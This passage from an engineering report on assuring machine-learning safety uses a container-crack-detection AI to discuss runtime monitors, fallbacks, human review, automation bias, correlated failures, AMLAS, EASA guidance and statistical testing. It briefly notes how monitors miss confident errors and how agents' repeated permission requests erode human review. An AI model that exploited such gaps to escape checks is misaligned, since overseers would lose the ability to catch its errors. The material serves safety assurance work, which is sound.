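A limit does not ensure that 45 litres is the right answer, so it works only if a wrong answer within the range does no harm. It would not work for the container AI, because "sound" and "cracked" are both permitted outputs and a wrong "sound" is dangerous. The only safe limit would be to allow just the answer "cracked", and a worker would then have to examine all 5,000 containers by hand.

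### Automatic monitors with a fallback

A monitor, or guard, checks a system while it runs and starts a fallback if something looks wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out how to argue for one in a collection of safety case templates that Adelard produced for Dstl, the British defence research laboratory. Their template divides the claim into parts for the AI, the guards and the recovery action. Applied to the container site, it might read:

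- The AI misses no more than 1 in 1,000 cracked containers when the images are within stated limits.
- The guards detect images outside those limits.
- A worker examines every container whose image the guards reject before it can enter the store.
- Side claim: together, these keep the overall miss rate within the requirement.

The argument depends mostly on the side claim, which must establish that the limits the guards enforce are the same ones within which the AI performs well.

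There are three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks the inputs and surroundings, for instance with a light meter that detects a failed lamp. A health guard checks the model for signs of trouble. A behaviour guard compares outputs with what is permitted or normal. For example, an AI that met the site's limits exactly would flag about 60 containers a year, or five a month. A month with no flags would therefore be suspicious, although it would not show which container the AI had got wrong.

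Health guards often use a measure of confidence. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, a network learns to give both a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm scores this mixture instead of P alone:

cP + (1 − c)T

Here T is the correct answer. A low c moves the mixture towards T and so reduces the error, while a separate penalty discourages the network from giving a low c every time. The network therefore learns to give a low c where its predictions tend to be wrong. But c is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes. Adelard advises against using any such number in a reliability calculation.

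Another method makes many copies of an input, randomly alters the features that most influenced the output, and measures how many copies get the same answer. This can expose an unstable answer, but it works poorly on unfamiliar inputs because the model may give the same wrong answer to all the copies. For example, if a crack barely shows on a matt container, the model might still classify every altered image as "sound".

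Adelard's 2026 monitor architecture helps to explain why such errors get through. It defines a safe region, in which the system causes no harm, and an effective region, in which specifications and tests indicate that the AI works. The operational envelope, the conditions expected in normal use, should lie inside both. If conditions leave the envelope but remain in both regions, the system may recover unaided; otherwise the monitors should intervene. For an AI, however, the effective region has no sharp boundary, and isolated failures can occur well inside it. For example, if the AI confidently passed a cracked container as sound from a photograph taken in perfect light, none of the guards would be triggered.

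Some safeguards detect unfamiliar inputs by learning from the training data what normal images look like. These detectors have many of the same assurance problems as the AI, and Adelard concludes that sites should not rely heavily on them at present.

A safety case needs stronger evidence for the guards than for the AI, so Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their template. Conventional tests can show that a light meter triggers at the right level. Testing whether a guard detects subtler changes is harder and may take more varied data than the developers used to validate the model. Workshops with outside experts also produced a list of defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, a guard may respond too late, share a faulty data feed with the AI, or intervene so readily that it makes the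 wider system unsafe.

The safety case needs a separate argument for the fallback. Adelard expects that a conventional system will rarely be able to take over the AI's task, so control will usually pass to a person. This suits the container site, where a container can be left until a worker arrives. The fallback for a vehicle at speed must work without human help until the vehicle has stopped.

### When a safe monitor makes the AI useless

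Critics object that a monitor strict enough to be safe may remove the reason for using an AI. Adelard acknowledges this trade-off. A site could restrict its AI to inputs it handled correctly in testing, but the AI would then lose the ability to handle new ones, one of the main attractions of machine learning. At the container site, guards that rejected 1 image in 5 would send 1,000 more containers a year to be examined by hand.

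This problem is harder for self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby consider using a simple emergency braking system as a guard. It might not need machine learning, but it would brake abruptly and would not cover every hazard. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but it would probably need machine learning, and engineers could not assure it to the same standard as the simple system.

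The paper proposes layers of safeguards like those in nuclear plants. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe envelope while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it if a safety parameter goes out of bounds. The strongest claim rests on the shutdown system alone. The limitation system has to support only the modest claim that it keeps shutdowns tolerably rare.

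In a car, the middle layer could use machine learning. Suppose the main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an unknown obstacle at the last moment and brake hard. A separate safety system, which also treats the object as unknown, could change lanes earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using different simple guards for different conditions, such as motorways and slow traffic, or changing how the vehicle is used. For example, a shuttle bus on its own isolated track would not need sophisticated perception.

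The objection is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Adelard gives the example of an AI that proposes designs for conventional software to evaluate. The AI can fail most of the time and still be useful, provided the software identifies the one good design.

Layering safeguards is convincing where an application has a safe fallback and can tolerate using it occasionally. At the container site, the fallback is examination by hand. Emergency braking is a weaker fallback because it can cause accidents and doesn't protect against some kinds of collision.

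### A simpler model with a veto

Adelard notes that some AI may be so complex that only another AI can monitor it, and that the monitoring AI could be simpler or easier to explain. The container site might add a small decision tree that looks for long, dark, narrow marks. If the neural network passes a container and the tree flags it, a worker examines it. The tree cannot clear a container that the network has flagged, so it cannot introduce new misses at this stage. It can add false alarms, and if it wrongly flagged 5% of sound containers, it would create about 250 needless examinations a year.

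The site must now claim that the tree catches a stated share of the cracks that the network misses. An engineer can read the tree's rules, which helps to show what it will do with a given set of measurements, but not whether those measurements capture real cracks. To show that, the site needs to test the tree on cracked containers that the network has passed. A good result on ordinary cracks would be weak evidence, because the network already finds nearly all of them.

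Two models that use the same image can also fail together, since neither will find a crack hidden by dirt on the lens. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of some proposed safety layers for self-driving cars, which check the main system's actions against that system's own picture of the road. If the picture leaves out a pedestrian, an action that endangers the pedestrian may pass the check. Separate sensors would help, though conflicting pictures can produce false alarms.

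The rule for combining the results also needs evidence. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car prioritized different sensors at different moments, and its classification of her kept changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. As a result, it never determined where she was heading.

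### Human review

A site that relies on a reviewer must claim that the reviewer will catch a stated share of the AI's errors under real working conditions. Adelard adds that operators need to be able, in a sense, to do the task themselves. The claimed catch rate is hard to support at the container site. If 10 cracked containers arrive each year and the AI misses 1 in 1,000 of them, a missed one will reach the inspector about once a century, so experience in service will provide almost no evidence of whether the inspector would catch it.

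The site could instead mix known cracked containers into the inspector's normal work. These should include some that the AI has passed, shown with its wrong verdict if the inspector would normally see it. The nine containers that the AI missed in its earlier trial would be a start, but nine are too few, because an inspector who misses 1 in 10 would still have a 39% chance of finding them all.

The main threat to the claim is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. An inspector who passes a cracked container because the AI did not flag it makes an error of omission.

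Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right:

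| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists made about three times as many errors when the AI's suggestion was wrong as when it was right. This comparison combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, so it does not show how much worse they did than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

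Other research suggests that the effect varies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the positive results came from online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. The mammogram experiment is an exception, because radiologists showed the bias on a task that is part of their job. A site should therefore not assume that expertise will protect its inspectors.

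Training may still help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised study of breast imaging decisions, found that training level had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09). The study involved only 20 resident doctors, who worked from written cases instead of images.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An inspector who can accept a verdict with one click but must complete a form to reject it has the same incentive to accept. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and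 repeatedly ask for permission. People begin to approve the requests without reading them closely, and may over time lose the skills needed to judge them.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experimental research in which making people decide before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. The container site doesn't always meet that condition. If the AI flags a container, it can mark the suspected crack for the inspector to check. If it passes a container, there is nothing to mark, and the inspector has to search the whole surface to check the verdict.

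The container site should therefore hide the AI's verdict until the inspector has recorded a judgement. This saves the inspector no time, because the inspector has to examine each container as if there were no AI. But if showing the verdict first leads inspectors to defer to the AI and miss 1 in 10 of its misses instead of 1 in 100, the AI's permitted miss rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

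### When failure rates can be multiplied

The chance that two checks both miss a crack is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(second check misses, given that the AI has missed)

It is tempting to use the second check's ordinary miss rate for the last term. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a miss by the AI makes a miss by the second check no more or less likely. Deference breaks that condition. So can a shared difficulty, even if the inspector never sees the AI's verdict. Suppose that 1 crack in 10 is faint, and that both checks find every clear crack:

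| | Clear cracks | Faint cracks | All cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses | None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Second check misses | None | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Both miss | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Multiplying the overall miss rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would give 1 crack in 100,000 missed by both checks. The true rate is ten times higher because the AI misses only faint cracks.

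Adding more checks does not remove the problem, because the checks can fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote will detect 99.1%. But if half of each sensor's misses are objects absent from all the sensors' training data, all five will miss those objects together, and the vote will miss just over 5% of objects instead of 0.9%. Some shared weaknesses do less damage. Rain may degrade all the sensors, for example, but their errors are likely to differ, and that disagreement serves as a warning.

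Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the simple argument that two systems which each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million. Nobody can feasibly run enough tests to validate independence at that level, and there is no strong reason to expect it, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They think evidence can support modest confidence in independence and that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but it is hard to know how much reliability a particular pair gains. In the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that engineers estimate how strongly failures are correlated, using experimental data where possible.

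Engineers can also choose safeguards that are less likely to fail together. Training a second copy of the AI on the same images in a different order provides some variety, but Adelard considers the effect unpredictable, and this training does not address errors in the requirements or the data. A check that uses a different physical principle is more promising. If the container site replaced its visual second check with a pressure test for leaks, the test might detect a crack that was faint in the image. The two checks could still fail together if both results were recorded against the wrong container.

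## Building evidence before deployment: requirements, data and development

A good test score is weak evidence that the container AI meets its limit of 1 miss in 1,000 if the test images were unlike those in service, or if the developers had trained the model on the test images. The site therefore also needs evidence about how the developers wrote the requirement, gathered the data and built the model before it can claim initial trustworthiness.

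### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method for producing this evidence is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage produces documents and a piece of the safety case, in the form of a GSN diagram whose blanks the team fills in. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so it suits the container AI better than a chatbot. At the container site, the stages might look like this:

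| Stage | Claim | Main artefacts | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scope | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined setting | Descriptions of the component, system and environment; the allocated requirements | The description omits a loading door that lets in daylight |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model properly express the safety requirements | Performance and robustness requirements; validation results | A 0.1 mm crack is much narrower than a pixel, so the images may not show it |
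| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them | All the cracked containers come from one supplier |
| 4. Model learning | The development approach is suitable, and the chosen model passes internal tests | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team tries 200 models and believes the best score |
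| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers have not used | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | A developer studies the verification images and retrains the model |
| 6. Deployment | The system still meets the safety requirements with the model installed | A log of deployment assumptions; integration test results | A compressed version of the model overlooks faint cracks |

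Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. In the first stage, engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable and estimate how many signs the car will encounter. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so they also work out in how many of those frames the software must detect the sign, and at what distance. They then require the software to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

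The 95% figure has to hold for each sign separately. If testers pooled the frames from all signs, a detector that detected 19 of 20 signs in every frame and always missed the other would score about 95%, and the car would drive straight through the junction with the missed sign.

The first stage also assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements. If that process overlooked something, such as the cracks around the lid weld, completing all six stages would not reveal the omission.

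In the second stage, engineers translate the safety requirements into terms that developers can train and test against. For the car, a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, replaces all three requirements. It combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well the box it draws overlaps the sign in the image. Someone must then show that a limit on overlap can replace a limit in metres. Paterson and colleagues propose showing that an overlap poor enough to breach the score also breaches the 1.2 metre limit. But safety depends on the converse, that any detection more than 1.2 metres out fails on overlap, because otherwise a model could pass while placing signs in the wrong positions.

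In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models, which differ because training is partly random. The best test score may therefore partly reflect luck. Suppose 200 candidates each miss, on average, 1 cracked container in 100. In a test on 200 cracked containers, about 27 of the candidates would miss none, and the team would pick one of those. AMLAS therefore separates the internal test data, which developers use to choose a model, from the verification data, which they must not see.

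For the fifth stage, Paterson and colleagues want verification data that are difficult but realistic, such as images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light. In their example, engineers increase the simulated fog until the model fails, at a level of 0.5 in an illustrative graph. The safety case can use that number only if someone establishes what density of real fog it represents. In the sixth stage, the car's small computer needs a version of the model with less precise weights, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

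### What the data must show

Much of a learned model's specification is implicit in its training examples, so an assessor has to examine them. Paterson and colleagues ask for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, also asks where the data came from and whether the test data are independent of the training data.

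Data are relevant if they resemble what the system will encounter in use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain. Paterson and colleagues would remove the images of signs that don't apply on British roads, but British signs with no German equivalent would still be missing. Most of the German signs also stand on the other side of the road. In the container example, images of cracked containers taken from other sites pose a similar problem when those sites use different cameras.

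Completeness means that the data cover the full range of operating conditions, including combinations of them. The stop-sign example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. Checking one condition at a time is much easier but can miss gaps, because a data set with plenty of fog and plenty of darkness might contain no foggy nights.

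EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes and counting the examples in each, though it expects most assessments of completeness to need extensive expert judgement as well. The count can reveal gaps only in conditions that somebody has listed. If nobody at the container site had listed coating type, the count would not have revealed a gap in the data on matt containers.

Balance concerns the number of examples of each class. Among 10,000 containers in normal operation, only about 20 would be cracked, which is too few to learn from, so the developers would have to add more cracked examples. But a model trained on equal numbers of cracked and sound containers will tend to flag too many in service, where nearly all are sound. The developers should therefore set its threshold using the proportions expected at the site.

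Accuracy depends heavily on the labels. Suppose a test includes 1,000 cracked containers, but the inspector labelled 20 with faint cracks as sound. If the AI passes the same 20 and flags the other 980, it will appear to have missed none, although its true miss rate is 1 in 50, twenty times the limit. More images labelled by the same inspector would not reveal the error. The site needs to check some labels by another method, such as a dye that seeps into cracks.

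Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what people have done to them since. EASA expects developers to be able to trace each data set to its source and reproduce every processing step. The record can reveal problems that are not visible in the images. For example, if another site deleted its blurred photographs before sharing the rest, the remaining images would look excellent, but a test on them would not show how the AI handles blur.

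For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the sets developers use in training. A site could follow this rule and still have a poor test. Suppose it has five photographs of each cracked container and randomly assigns 20% of the photographs to the test set. No photograph is in both sets, but more than 99% of the test photographs show a container that is also in the training set. The model could then score well by recognising particular rust stains. To prevent this, the site should assign whole containers, and preferably whole batches, to one set or the other.

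### From good data to a requirement met in use

The argument that connects the data to the AI's behaviour in service has four steps:

1. Data that meet the data requirements make it possible to train a model that meets the safety requirement.
2. The training data meet the data requirements.
3. Training has produced such a model, as its results on independent verification data show.
4. The inputs in service will be like the verification data, so the model will meet the requirement in use.

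The word "possible" in the first step, which comes from Paterson and colleagues, limits the claim about training data. Developers can start with excellent data and still produce a poor model, so the third step relies on a test. Relevant and complete training data make a good model more likely, while the relevance and completeness of the verification data determine how much evidence a good score provides.

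The two methods differ on what the verification set should contain. EASA asks for all the data sets to be complete and representative. Paterson and colleagues think verification data need not be complete or balanced, and should include more than the usual share of hard cases. In the earlier example, 1 crack in 10 is faint, and the AI misses 1 in 100 faint cracks but no clear ones. In service it would miss 1 crack in 1,000, which just meets the limit. On a verification set in which half the cracks are faint, it would miss 1 in 200 and appear to fail.

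The harder set is better for finding weaknesses, but its overall score does not estimate the miss rate in service. The site can correct for this by weighting the results for faint and clear cracks according to how common each is. It could also keep a second set with the expected mix.

EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model will perform in use than in training. One such bound is:

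G < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here G is the gap between the two error rates and N is the number of training examples. The VC dimension, d, measures how complex a pattern this type of model can fit, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a simple model with d = 100, 10,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.23. This would allow an error rate 23 percentage points higher in use than in training, so the bound can't show that the model meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The developers would need about 1.7 billion images to bring the bound down to 0.001.

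Deep networks usually have a far higher VC dimension. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. Tests on fresh data give tighter estimates, but they still require many cracked containers.

The bound also assumes that the training examples are a random sample of the conditions in use, so it takes the fourth step of the argument for granted, as does any statistical estimate from a test. That step fails when the matt containers arrive. The site can strengthen it by controlling the AI's inputs, for instance by fixing the lamps and sending any container with an unfamiliar coating for examination by hand.

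### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. It sets numbered objectives and suggests ways to meet them, whereas AMLAS supplies patterns for an argument. Applicants must define the operating conditions, state the data requirements, and document the model and its training. EASA presents the objectives as a first set on which to base formal rules, not as definitive guidance. The objectives cover AI that assists or works in a team with people, and exclude systems that keep learning in service.

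Under one of the objectives, EASA wants developers to pass requirements that emerge during development to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Suppose the container AI's developers discard every image taken while a lamp was broken. This creates a requirement that all the lamps work, and the engineers who design the guards may not know about it.

The first issue of the guidance became part of aircraft certification through a special condition, which EASA can impose when its normal specifications do not cover a novel design. The condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), also known as SC-AI-01, followed proposals from applicants to build neural networks into their systems. In it, EASA asks the applicant to comply with each applicable objective in that first issue, and adds no accuracy target or test. To justify the condition, EASA cited gaps in its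 existing specifications on explainability and ethics, but not on data.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority has published SC-AI-01 on its consultation site, adding a UK cover page to EASA's text. Publication does not by itself make the condition a UK requirement. The text refers only to the first issue of the guidance, which covers AI that assists people, so anyone applying it to AI that works in a team with people would have to establish which objectives to use.

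American researchers are testing an approach based on properties instead of objectives. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue for the intent, correctness and innocuity of a neural network, the same three properties Bloomfield and Rushby use to describe verification. Their hypothetical system uses camera images to steer an aircraft towards the centre of the runway after touchdown. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. Paul and colleagues maintain that the argument must connect a model's data and robustness to hazards of the whole aircraft, because studying the model in isolation is not enough. The property-based approach gives developers more freedom than a list of objectives but leaves assessors with more to judge.

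### The nuclear regulator's sandbox

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has tried out this kind of argument in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and site operators explore a new technology together without making a formal decision about it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the seven-month project, which examined realistic proposals for using computer vision to inspect welds and characterise nuclear waste. The participants built mock safety cases around three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. These claims are close to required, initial and continued trustworthiness.

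The two uses covered three tasks:

| Task | What the AI would do | Performance target or current result |
|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Find defects in radiographs and decide which need action | Detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence |
| Sludge handling | Estimate how runny waste sludge is from video of falling drops, and advise an operator how far to fill a container | Characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three |
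| Waste sorting | Pick out specific items by sight, before a gamma detector checks their radioactivity | Currently detects about 80%; the aim is to match a manual process with no misplaced waste |

ONR expected evidence that the AI was suitable for the task, the data were adequate, the testing was robust and the supporting tools were of good quality. It also expected a comparison with the alternatives over the system's lifetime, in keeping with the ALARP test. In the near term, each application will probably need its own evidence framework. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it stressed that this was not a formal position and that the outcome would depend on the detailed designs.

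The weld inspectors have trouble supplying examples of defects because good manufacturing produces so few. ONR advises developers to decide at the outset whether data from other applications or synthetic images would be appropriate. Developers trained and tested the existing models only on images with defects. Such tests can measure how many defects the AI finds, but not how often it would flag a sound weld.

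One AI component finds defects and a second decides which ones matter, so the system catches a serious defect only if both are right. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the system would only just meet the 90% target. At 90%, 10 in every 100 serious defects would be among the radiographs that the AI had cleared, and a radiographer would review only a sample of those. If the radiographer checked 1 in 20, the sample would include, on average, 0.5 of those 10 defects. The safety case would therefore depend heavily on other layers of protection, which ONR expected the system to have.

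For the sludge task, the developers had not yet created the training data. They will probably film materials of known consistency on a test rig, and will then have to show that these fall like real sludge. Their target of at least two correct answers in every set of three drops also lacks a success rate, which it needs because no AI can guarantee that result every time. An AI that was right on 80% of drops would meet the target in about 90% of sets, if its errors were independent.

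In waste sorting, the gamma detector checks the items that the AI has identified. If it checks only those items, it cannot catch any that the AI overlooks. ONR also found little real-world data for comparing AI with its alternatives. Sites that buy their AI may not get access to the training data, because suppliers may treat it as their intellectual property. The site remains legally accountable even if its supplier withholds evidence.

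### Two legs, and the limits of process evidence

British nuclear regulation already uses a two-legged approach to judge safety-critical software. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), Adelard describes both legs. The first, production excellence, requires good design practice, a modern quality management system, and a test programme that checks every function. The second, independent confidence building, requires a separate team to check the finished software, how the developers produced it, and whether their tests were adequate.

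Adelard found three ways to interpret the relationship between the legs. Each leg might be enough on its own, with both together adding confidence. The first might establish that the software is fit for purpose, while the second looks for weaknesses. Or the first might show only that the developers worked well, leaving the second to establish fitness for purpose. On the last interpretation, a site with an excellent development process but a limited independent check would have hardly any evidence about how its AI behaves.

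The legs are also difficult to apply to machine learning. The container AI has only one function, finding cracks, but nobody can check it on every possible image. Adelard asks how anyone can check a specification that is embedded in the training data. An independent team could at least reinspect a sample of the containers and compare its findings with the labels. It could also collect its own cracked containers for a final test, instead of just reviewing the developers' results.

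Process evidence shows what the developers did, so a further argument must connect this to what the system does. Adelard's report for ONR describes a lack of theories for making this connection, even for conventional software. For example, diverse development methods can be shown to improve reliability on average, but a particular system must still be evaluated to establish whether its reliability has improved and by how much.

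The same difficulty arises if the 200 candidate models share the same data, staff and procedures, and differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. One model may miss twice as many cracks as another, but the process evidence is equally good for all of them, so only evidence about the finished models can distinguish them.

That evidence depends on the process. If the site reports that its AI missed no cracks in the final test, the result could be due to a good model or a flawed test. To tell which, an assessor needs the data log to confirm that the developers had never seen the test containers, and the labelling records to confirm that the cracked ones were correctly labelled.

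## Testing before deployment: how much is enough

Suppose the container site has a set of cracked containers that the developers have never seen and whose labels the site trusts. The AI examines them one after another and finds every crack. The site must decide how many containers in a row the AI has to get right to show that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the failure rate that the site wants to rule out. If the AI's true rate were p, it would pass one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The site needs n to be large enough that an AI this bad would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

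(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. The exact numbers for the container site are:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cracked containers needed, with no miss | Time to collect them at 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 years |
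| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000 years |

If the AI misses nothing in 2,995 test cases, the site can claim with 95% confidence that the AI's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that an AI with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at least a 95% chance of missing a case during the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this AI's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, because that probability also depends on what the site knew before the test.

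A miss doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. With one miss the site needs about 4,740 cracked containers, and with two about 6,290. The site must choose its plan before it starts. If it meant to stop at 2,995 and went on to 4,740 only because of a miss, an AI with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would get two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

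An AI that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. One that misses 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the site needs, would still have a 26% chance of missing at least one of the 2,995 containers. An AI would need a miss rate of about 1 in 58,000 to have a 95% chance of passing. The developers must therefore aim for a miss rate well below the limit, or the site must pay for a larger test that allows a few misses.

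The limit on false alarms is much easier to check. A run of 299 sound containers without a flag would show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100, and the site receives that many in about three weeks. Testing on unsound containers, which are the dangerous ones, is harder because they are rare.

### Making cracks to order

No site can wait 300 years to collect its test set. Fifty sites with similar cameras and containers could pool their cracked containers and collect enough in six years. Otherwise, engineers have to crack scrap containers or use software to draw cracks on images of undamaged ones.

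The safety case then also needs a claim that the AI misses these artificial cracks about as often as real ones. This could easily be false. A saw cut is straight and clean, while a real crack may branch and fill with rust, so an AI could find 2,995 saw cuts and still miss 1 real crack in 50. With drawn cracks, the AI might learn to detect traces of the drawing software. The site can check for this by making similar edits to crack-free images, without adding a crack, and seeing whether the AI flags them.

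Tests on real cracks can only roughly confirm that the artificial cracks resemble them. Missing none of 200 real cracks would rule out a miss rate above about 1 in 67, which is 15 times the limit. The site has to support the rest of the claim in other ways. It could make the artificial cracks through the same corrosion and loads that cause real ones in service, compare their width and contrast with those of real cracks, and ask inspectors to try to tell the two apart.

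The second check is even harder to test. To show that it misses no more than 1 in 100 of the cracked containers that get past the AI, the site must test it on 299 such containers. An AI that misses 1 in 1,000 cracked containers would have to examine about 299,000 of them to miss that many.

### The conditions behind the rule

Bloomfield and Rushby say that it might seem feasible to establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by testing, but that a statistically valid test is very demanding. The rule depends on four conditions, and if any of them isn't met, a long run without failures proves little.

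The trials must be independent. Suppose the site reaches 3,000 trials by taking ten photographs of each of 300 cracked containers. If the AI finds a crack in one photograph, it will probably find it in the other nine. If all ten always get the same verdict, the site has run only 300 trials and can claim only 1 in 100. Containers from one production batch can cause a milder version of this problem, because their welds may share flaws.

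The labels must be more accurate than the AI is supposed to be. If 1 in 1,000 of the test containers labelled "cracked" is really sound, a perfect AI will pass it, and that will be scored as a miss. In a test of 2,995 containers, a perfect AI would have about a 95% chance of at least one such miss. If the site reinspects every apparent miss and corrects the wrong labels, it removes only the errors that count against the AI. Reinspection won't find cracked containers that the inspectors labelled as sound, because those containers never enter the test.

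The test must also match the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in use. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must sample from this profile accurately, and that using a system "randomly" does not achieve this. Suppose 60 of the 2,995 test containers have faint cracks and the AI finds them all. For faint cracks, this rules out only miss rates above about 1 in 20. If 1 in 5 cracks in service is faint, the overall miss rate could be as high as 1 in 100 without contradicting the test.

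Finally, the system must stay the same. If the developers retrain the AI after every 1,000 containers, then after three clean runs the final version has passed only 1,000 trials, enough to claim a failure rate of about 1 in 330. A system can also change without anyone editing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want evidence that nothing, such as data left in memory, builds up over time, because a one-day test would not reveal a fault that appears after a month.

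### Weighting test results by expected use

If the test mix differs from the expected use, the site can correct for it by weighting, as in this example:

| Kind of crack | Share of cracks in use | Miss rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in the wall | 80% | 0.0002 | 0.00016 |
| Faint, in the wall | 15% | 0.002 | 0.00030 |
| At the lid weld | 5% | 0.01 | 0.00050 |
| All | 100% | | 0.00096 |

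The AI just meets the limit of 0.001. If the share of cracks at the lid weld doubled to 10%, and the share of clear wall cracks fell by the same five percentage points, the overall rate would rise to 0.00145. The site could calculate this without another test.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, apply the same sum to thousands of tiny regions, which they call cells. They call the method a reliability assessment model. Its output is the probability that the AI misclassifies the next random input:

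λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the AI gets wrong. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct answer. Dong and colleagues estimate the size from the distance between the closest examples with different labels.
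2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, by smoothing the distribution of data collected in use.
3. Try random inputs within each cell and count the errors. A cell takes its correct answer from any labelled example inside it. If it contains none, the AI's own majority verdict serves as the correct answer. If it contains examples with different labels, it counts as failing completely.
4. Add up the weighted results and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty in the estimates.

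They first tried this on three artificial sets of points in a square, where they could examine every cell:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error over all cells | Error weighted by expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
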